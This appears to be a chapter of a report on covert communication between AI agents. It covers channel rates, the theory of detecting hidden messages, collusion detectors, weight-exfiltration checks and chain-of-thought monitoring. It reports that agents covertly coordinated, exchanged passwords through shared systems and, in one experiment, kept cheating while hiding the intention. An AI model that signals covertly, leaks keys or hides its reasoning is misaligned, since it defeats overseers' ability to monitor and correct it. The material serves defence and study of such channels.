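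Maurice, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Hello from the Other Side*, also used the cache, sending more than 45 kilobytes a second in Amazon's cloud. They corrected errors caused by other programs' activity, and the connection was reliable enough to carry an ordinary remote-login session. Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh (2017), in *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs*, sent more than four million bits a second between two programs on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

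Heat carries data much more slowly. Pinheiro describes BitWhisper, a 2015 experiment at Ben-Gurion University in which one computer warmed up by working hard and another detected the change with its built-in temperature sensors. The computers were not connected and stood up to 40 centimetres apart. The channel carried one to eight bits an hour. Heat has a shorter distance to travel within a single processor, where Masti, Rai and colleagues (2015) reached 12.5 bits a second in *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms*.

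The table shows how long each channel would take, at its published rate, to carry a 256-bit encryption key or a one-megabyte file.

| Channel | Published rate | 256-bit key | One megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between two computers, 2015 | up to 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 years |
| Cache in Amazon's cloud, 2009 | 0.2 bits a second | 21 minutes | 15 months |
| Heat within one processor, 2015 | 12.5 bits a second | 20 seconds | 7 days |
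| Memory connection in Amazon's cloud, 2012 | 100 bits a second | 3 seconds | 22 hours |
| Cache in Amazon's cloud, 2017 | 45 kilobytes a second | under a millisecond | 22 seconds |
| Graphics processor, 2017 | 4 million bits a second | under a millisecond | 2 seconds |

These rates come from researchers who controlled both programs and had time to tune them, so they show what is possible rather than what an improvising agent would achieve. But the best published rate for a cache channel in Amazon's cloud rose nearly two-million-fold in eight years, mostly because people found better methods. When OpenAI's agents get a low rate from a cache channel, it may reflect how far they developed the method more than the limits of the hardware.

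### How slow is slow enough?

The US government's Orange Book of 1985 classed a covert channel as "high" in capacity above 100 bits a second, roughly the speed at which many computer terminals then ran. A channel that fast could copy out whatever a user could see on the screen. The Orange Book considered channels below one bit a second acceptable in most settings, because removing them all could make a computer impractically slow. It also called for designers to provide, where possible, a way to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

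The limits make sense for documents. At one bit a second, a spy could steal about 11 kilobytes a day, or a few pages of text, and a large archive would take centuries. Stealing a modern AI model's weights this way would also take too long to be practical.

A slow channel is enough to leak a password or key, which the receiver can then use to fetch the documents by a faster route. At one bit a second, a 20-character password takes less than three minutes to send and a 256-bit key a little over four. At one bit every ten seconds, the key takes 43 minutes. Agents on OpenAI's message boards were exchanging passwords by late June, and many of their other messages would also have been short if reduced to the essentials. The agents on the German wiki sometimes had 65 seconds to answer a question about a statistic. A four-digit number needs 14 bits, so a channel slow enough to be acceptable under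 the Orange Book could have delivered it well within that time.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels: Here to Stay?*, argued that capacity alone is therefore the wrong measure. Capacity is an average over the long run, and a channel can have a capacity of zero and still deliver a short message. Suppose the first bit takes one second and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Then *n* bits take

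2ⁿ − 1 seconds,

and the average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer. Yet a four-digit PIN, at 14 bits, arrives in about four and a half hours. They proposed that designers should also ask how long a short message would take to get through and how accurately it would arrive.

For an agent, a more practical limit is the total that can leak during a run. At one bit a second, an hour's run can leak at most 450 bytes. That is more than enough for a key, but a company can also make keys and passwords expire. If a password expires after ten minutes, it will be useless by the time a channel that needs 27 minutes has transmitted it. However, services that use such passwords have to renew them constantly, and expiry doesn't protect information that stays valuable, such as a medical diagnosis or the answer to a test question.

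### Defences and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to run agents on separate machines, so that they can't signal through a shared cache, memory or local disk. But in the example above, this would take 5,000 machines instead of 250, and most would be nearly idle. A company can avoid much of this expense by letting agents that have permission to talk share a machine and separating only the others. It would also have to separate shared resources outside the machine, including network storage and services like OpenAI's offline web system.

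Dividing the cache takes fewer resources. Some processors let the operating system reserve part of the cache for each program, so that one program's data can't push out another's. Each program then has a smaller cache and may run more slowly, and the hardware can divide the cache into only a limited number of parts. Programs still share other resources, such as the connection to memory. Heat also passes between programs despite such barriers. Masti and colleagues designed their experiment for systems that already ran programs on separate processor cores or at separate times.

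Engineers often design this kind of defence against side channels, so the results may not apply to covert channels. In *CATalyst*, Fangfei Liu and colleagues (2016) reserved a protected part of the cache for sensitive data such as encryption keys, which slowed standard test programs by less than 1% on average. This protects an honest program from another program spying on it, but does little against two cooperating programs, which can signal through the part of the cache that all programs share.

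A coarser clock makes small differences in speed harder to see. *Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time* (Wei-Ming Hu, 1991) describes how engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation made the clocks of a secure computer slightly irregular for this reason. Browser makers did something similar in January 2018, after researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways of stealing data through traces left in the cache. Mozilla made Firefox's clock less precise and switched off a feature that web pages could have used as a substitute clock. These changes impair software that needs accurate times, including the tools that programmers use to find out why a program is slow. An agent that writes software may need those tools too. A coarse clock also helps little against slow signals, since a program can detect that a storage device has been busy for several seconds even with a clock accurate only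 to the second.

Adding noise means filling the machine with irregular activity unrelated to any message. In the earlier example, the sender makes a machine busy or quiet once a second. If the receiver misjudges one signal in ten, each signal carries about 0.53 bits and a 256-bit key takes at least eight minutes. If noise raises the error rate to four in ten, the channel still works but is eighteen times slower, and the key takes almost two and a half hours. The machine has to do useless work to produce the noise, which slows down everyone's programs, as Lampson's masking could.

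After its tests, OpenAI added monitoring checks to recognise attempts to use these channels, according to 虎嗅网. Apart from the monitoring overhead, this leaves the machines as fast and as fully used as before, but it detects messages rather than preventing them, so it may be too late to protect a key that has already reached its reader. Watching the network won't help, because data exchanged inside one physical machine never crosses it, as Tom's Hardware points out. The checks have to cover how programs use the hardware, where much legitimate work also comes in bursts. For example, an agent compiling a large program will keep the disk busy, stop, and start again without sending any message.

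## How covert channels are detected, and what detection cannot do

An overseer can look for a covert channel in what agents write, in how they behave, or in the design of the systems they share. Each of these checks would probably have exposed OpenAI's July message board. Its posts were readable, agents created more than a million directories to send files, and an engineer listing what agents could change in the package store would eventually have come to directory names. Deliberately hidden channels are harder to find, and for messages hidden in text, that difficulty can be measured mathematically.

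### How much a hidden message changes the text

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a choice between two explanations for a letter. Either the prisoner wrote it in the ordinary way, or it carries a hidden message. Each explanation gives every possible letter a probability. Call the ordinary probabilities P_C and the probabilities for message-carrying letters P_S. Cachin measures the difference between them by their divergence:

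D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible text *x*. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they move apart.

Suppose an agent normally writes "start" and "begin" equally often, but writes "start" 60% of the time when it is hiding a message. For one choice between the two words,

D = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits.

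A single word therefore provides almost no evidence. But if the choices are independent, their divergences add up, so a hundred choices give about 3 bits. The table shows how this affects a tester who counts how often "start" appears and raises an alarm only at a count that ordinary text would reach at most 1% of the time.

| Choices examined | Alarm if "start" appears | Hidden messages caught |
|---|---|---|
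| 20 | 16 times or more | 5% |
| 100 | 63 times or more | 31% |
| 500 | 277 times or more | 98% |

According to Stein's lemma, if the tester keeps the false-alarm rate fixed, the chance of missing a message eventually halves with every 34 or so further choices. Smaller shifts take far more text to detect. If the agent wrote "start" 51% of the time instead of 60%, the divergence would be about a hundred times smaller, and the tester would need about a hundred times as many choices.

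Unlike real overseers, the tester in this example also knows which word to count. Someone who checks a thousand pairs of words, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, should expect about ten alarms from ordinary text.

### When the divergence is zero

If the divergence is zero, every text is as likely with a hidden message as without one. Any test amounts to a list of texts that it flags, and ordinary writers produce those texts just as often as writers who are hiding messages. A test that catches 95% of hidden messages will therefore also flag 95% of ordinary texts. Neither more text nor better software helps, because processing data cannot increase the divergence.

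Text can pass a test for hidden messages and still contain one, because the receiver has something the tester lacks, such as a key or a prior agreement. For example, if an agent would normally choose between "start" and "begin" at random, it could use those choices to encode a message for the receiver, and they could still look random to everyone else.

The result applies only to tests of the text itself. The steganographic gap proposed by Anwar and colleagues instead compares what the receiver and a sentinel can do with the text. If the receiver can do something the sentinel can't, the gap could reveal a message even at zero divergence. But the overseer would need access to the receiver, including any key it uses.

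Zero divergence also depends on what counts as ordinary. A string of random digits is perfectly hidden among other random digits, but Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners send each other random digits. He also allows what counts as ordinary to vary with circumstances everyone knows about, such as the news or the weather. An overseer of AI agents likewise needs a different baseline for each kind of task, because a long list of numbers is normal when an agent is filling in a spreadsheet but odd when it is translating a manual. With a poor baseline, a test may miss real messages and flag harmless ones.

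Hopper, Langford and von Ahn set a less demanding standard in 2002, requiring only that nobody with realistic computing power could tell the two kinds of text apart. They proved that hidden messages can meet it, even when the warden alters letters on the way, as long as one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes they exist. An overseer therefore can't expect to find a test of content that works against every possible sender.

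The proof concerns what is possible in principle, but agents that have never been in contact still have to settle on the same method. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents were limited more by the difficulty of agreeing on a scheme than by a lack of skill.

### Rare messages and false alarms

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when hidden messages are rare. If agents send a million messages and 100 of them hide something, a test that catches 95% of the hidden messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

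- Of the 100 hidden messages, it flags 95.
- Of the 999,900 ordinary messages, it flags 9,999.
- Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is 0.94%.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 840 hours checking alarms, and more than 99 in 100 of them will be false. Staff may well stop checking carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the test would have to flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary messages.

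A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about 90 hidden messages and 100 ordinary ones will set off both, so nearly half of the remaining alarms will be real. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a harmless message full of strange abbreviations is likely to set off both tests.

The share of real alarms also depends on where the overseer looks. In the part of the package store that held the main July message board, about 1.2 million of roughly 20 million entries carried the agents' mark. The same imperfect test would give about 1.1 million correct alarms and 190,000 false ones there, so 86% of the alarms would be real. The investigators needed only a text search, though, because they knew where the messages were and what they looked like.

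According to Cachin, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner misses a share of at least 2⁻ᴰ of the hidden messages, or about 13% when the divergence D is 3 bits. He may miss more, and in the example of "start" and "begin" he would miss all of them, because an ordinary writer could produce any sequence of the two words by chance.

### Looking for coordination in behaviour

Agents also leave evidence in their tool calls, their timing and the results of their work. Secret coordination may affect those results even if each message looks normal. Suppliers' agents that bid on the same procurement platform, for example, might agree in advance who will win each contract. The platform's owner can't inspect the agents' weights or instructions, because the agents belong to other companies.

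Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for this situation. It looks for five things:

- a link, over many runs, between what one agent writes and what happens afterwards;
- results that depend on which agent is which, when the agents ought to be interchangeable;
- wording that is unusual for the task;
- patterns in the timing of messages and actions;
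- patterns in the tools that agents call and the details they enter.

The detector combines these into one score. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores from runs known to have no covert communication, or 99.9% if the overseer wants fewer false alarms.

To illustrate the first item on the list, suppose agent A calls its bid "competitive" in half of the auctions, and agent B wins 80% of those auctions and 20% of the rest. B's overall chance of winning is 50%, so an observer who hasn't read A's message has one bit of uncertainty about the result. Reading the message reduces that uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so A's wording carries about 0.28 bits of information about the result.

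This doesn't prove that A was sending B a signal. A might use the word for small contracts, and B might specialise in them. Copies of one model are especially likely to cause this confusion, because they may respond to the same event in the same way without communicating. Comparing the score with scores from runs without covert signalling helps only if those runs contain the same kinds of contracts and agents.

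Ghanem's planned experiment has three settings: sealed-bid auctions, reviewers scoring submissions, and agents reviewing program code. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents would take part, with none, a quarter or half of them colluding. The secret would typically be one to three bits a round, which is enough to name the winner of an auction. The overseer would see all, half or a quarter of the activity. Colluding agents could change their secret code over up to eight rounds in response to the detector, which is a much fairer test than having them use a fixed one.

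The detection rates in the paper are placeholders for results that Ghanem has yet to measure, so nobody can say how well the detector works. The paper does prove a limit on how well it, or any other detector with the same evidence, could work. With the divergence *D* in bits and a false-alarm rate of α, the share of collusion that a test catches can be at most

α + √(0.35 D).

For a single choice between "start" and "begin", with 1% false alarms, the limit on detection is about 11%. If the total divergence stays the same and the overseer sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit is about 6%. The formula is useful mainly when there is little evidence. After about a hundred such choices, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the detection rate, although the simple count in the earlier table still caught only 31%.

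A sender generally has to send less information to reduce the divergence. Ghanem therefore expects detectors to work above some rate of communication and fail below it. An auditor could use such a threshold to estimate how much information might have got through unnoticed, which is more honest than certifying that no channel exists. But colluding agents may need only a small amount, as the auction example shows.

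The limit assumes an overseer who only watches. An overseer who delays messages or makes agents use a fixed format changes the channel, and may disrupt it or learn more about it. Keeping records that link an agent's sessions also lets weak evidence build up. Both measures make agents somewhat less convenient to use, and long-term records may contain private information.

In the planned experiment, researchers tell agents to collude, but collusion that arises on its own during training may be harder to recognise. Agents can also coordinate through true statements made in the open, which a detector built to find hidden codes would miss.

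### Recomputing a model's answers

An overseer who has the model can check its output much more directly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to do this when an intruder controls the server that runs a model and steals the weights by hiding them in the model's answers to customers.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should get nearly the same answer. The check works as follows:

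1. A separate machine records every question, answer and seed.
2. A trusted server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the same model on each one, using the recorded seed.
4. It compares the tokens in the answer with those that an honest run would have chosen.
5. Staff investigate if there are too many unlikely tokens.

Step 3 takes less computation than writing the answer did. The trusted server already has the whole text, so it can calculate the probabilities for every position at once, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently. It also needs to check only a small share of the answers. Suppose a company sends out a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages, or 500 million messages, and 1% of them hide data. Checking one message in 5,000 would pick up about a thousand of those that hide data every day.

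The server can't require the tokens to match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of addition. That order can change with the number of other questions the machine is handling. In the paper's experiments, about 2% of tokens could differ for this reason alone. So the server estimates how likely an untampered run would be to produce each token, and flags any token whose likelihood is below a threshold.

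An intruder who wants to avoid an alarm can use only tokens that the server would accept. If the server accepts *k* tokens at a position, the intruder can send at most log₂ *k* bits there. If a 100-token answer has one acceptable token at 98 positions and two acceptable tokens at each of the other two, it can carry at most 2 bits. Without the check, an intruder free to choose among 130,000 tokens could send about 17 bits at each position, or about 1,700 in all.

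The researchers tested the method on 500 questions from real chatbot conversations, using four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. With the largest model, the check left an intruder with less than 0.5% of the original capacity. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, and the company might find the intruder or replace the model in that time. This limit applies to any intruder under the paper's assumptions, so it doesn't depend on guessing the intruder's code.

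The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate is per token, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at 1%, but at 0.01% only about one such answer in twenty would contain any. The company would also have to decide whether to total the alarms by customer, answer or machine, and the researchers say no single choice is right for every kind of attack.

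The method requires records that nobody can alter, a trusted server that the intruder hasn't reached, and a random selection that the intruder can't predict. It also assumes there are no side channels, so it does nothing about signals sent through timing or a processor's cache.

For AI agents, the most important limit of recomputing a model's output on a trusted server is that it detects only interference with the model, not the model's own intentions. An agent that decides to leave a message for another agent is running normally, so the trusted server would produce the same message and find nothing wrong. Recomputing the output of PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main July board, would have confirmed that the model wrote its request for ideas.

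### Listing what agents share

Tests of content and behaviour can find a channel only after someone has used it. Engineers can find channels earlier, in a system's design, with Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, from 1983. The matrix has a row for each property of the system that more than one party can affect or observe, and a column for each operation that they can carry out. The engineer marks a cell R (for reference) if the operation reveals the property, and M (for modify) if the operation changes it.

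For a simplified package store, the matrix might look like this:

| Property | Fetch a package | Upload a file | Create a directory | List the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of files | R | M | | |
| Names of directories | | | M | R |
| Record of recent downloads | M | | | R |
| Speed of the server | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M |

A row with both an R and an M is a possible channel, because one agent can change the property and another can observe the change. All four rows here have both. If the engineer blocks uploads, the first row loses its only M and that channel closes, but the other three remain. Similarly, after OpenAI repaired its store in early July, directory names were still open as a channel.

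Some links are indirect. Suppose creating a directory fails when the store's disk is full. An agent that gets the error can then infer something about how much other agents have uploaded, even though creating a directory doesn't show it their files. Kemmerer's method includes a step for adding such links until there are none left to add.

The engineer then decides which candidates matter. A candidate works only if each agent has access to the operation it needs and the two can act in the right order. A timing channel also needs something that serves as a clock. A candidate may be harmless because the two agents are allowed to communicate anyway, or because the receiver would learn nothing new.

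The main advantage of the matrix is that it identifies possible channels however the messages are encoded. A directory name is a possible channel whether the agents write in plain English or in a cipher that no test could detect. The matrix also gives engineers a list of things to change. Checking signatures on weight files, separating agents' memories and dividing up a processor's cache all remove entries from it.

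However, the matrix contains only the properties that somebody thought to include. Lampson had the same worry in 1973 about listing the channels in an operating system. A real package store has far more than four operations, and each software update can add another. A complete matrix is infeasible for agents with web access, because every site that accepts text would need a row. Engineers can instead restrict the columns, for example by letting agents read pages but not submit anything. Even this may leave gaps, since the university statistics page publicly recorded agents' queries.

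### Whether one agent can affect what another sees

The matrix helps engineers look for channels one at a time. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the absence of any channel in 1982, and called it noninterference. What one party does must not change what the other sees. For agents A and B, take any sequence *w* of their actions, and let *w*′ be the same sequence with all of A's actions removed. A does not interfere with B if

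view_B(w) = view_B(w′) for every sequence w,

where view_B is everything that B can observe, including error messages.

Suppose A creates a directory called "help" and B then lists the contents of the store. If B sees "help", its view would have been different without A, so the store fails the test. If each agent has its own copy of the store, B sees the same list either way. But the copies might still run on one server, and B's downloads might take 2.1 seconds when A is busy and 1.4 seconds when it isn't. If B's view includes how long its downloads take, the separate copies fail as well.

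The definition applies to one direction at a time, so a company can let B affect A while forbidding A to affect B. It is less useful when A and B are allowed to exchange messages, because B's view is then supposed to depend on what A does. The company then needs a narrower rule about which information may pass. Hiding an extra message inside the permitted ones raises the same problem as Lampson's example of the customer's bill.

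A test can show that a system violates noninterference, but no number of tests can show that it never does. With ten possible actions, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty actions, and trying a million of them a second would take about three million years. Engineers can sometimes prove noninterference mathematically instead. But the proof applies to a description of the system, so it doesn't cover signals sent through the processor's cache if the description leaves the cache out.

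On real hardware, A will nearly always affect B's timing a little, so a practical test is to run B many times with A busy and many times with A idle, then compare the timings statistically. Cachin's divergence can measure this difference too. The engineer wants the divergence to be zero, unlike the warden, who can't detect hidden messages in letters when it is zero.

OpenAI looked for failures of this kind in October by having its own models try to communicate between isolated tasks. The search found a link that engineers had left out of their tables, the shared cache of website certificates. A successful attempt proves that a channel exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none does, because a better attacker or a longer search might still find one.

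### Reading agents' reasoning

The reasoning that agents write before they act can sometimes show whether they have used a channel and why, which a list of possible channels doesn't. It helped OpenAI and the outside investigators reconstruct what had happened on the package store's message boards, but the researchers who found the German wiki had only the posts to work from.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also catch a channel that tests of content would miss. If the agent plans a hidden message in its written reasoning, an overseer can find the plan there, however well the agent hides the message afterwards. This fails if the agent doesn't write down a plan or the overseer can't read it. A company usually can't read the reasoning of another company's agents, and subliminal learning passes on traits without anyone planning it.

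People can't read the reasoning of thousands of agents, so companies have other models do most of the monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers: probes of a model's internal activity, a model that reviews what agents do, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response. Layers are a sensible way to catch rare messages, provided that the low-compute early checks miss few real cases and the later ones remove most of the false alarms. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current activity. Recorded incidents are useful for checking whether the system would catch another message board, but less useful for checking whether it would catch a channel that nobody has seen before.

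Training a model not to write down bad intentions can make its reasoning a worse guide to what it is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but went on cheating.

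This experiment concerned cheating on programming tasks, but the same thing could plausibly happen with a covert channel. If training punished agents for writing "I'll leave a note for the others" in their reasoning, they might stop leaving notes, or they might keep leaving them without writing about it. Baker and colleagues advise developers against putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning during training. A developer who follows this advice can still use the reasoning to find a problem, then change the tasks or close the channel, but the model may keep the same intentions in the meantime.

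Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even if nobody penalises it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, since it could then plan something without leaving a record. The other is how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning, since it could then leave things out on purpose. Models that were better at predicting text did better without written reasoning, and so did models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote.

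The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. They call the two signs imperfect, and a model that could hide its plans won't necessarily do so. But developers commonly use reinforcement learning and model-written training data to improve agents, so they can't easily give up these methods to avoid the trend.
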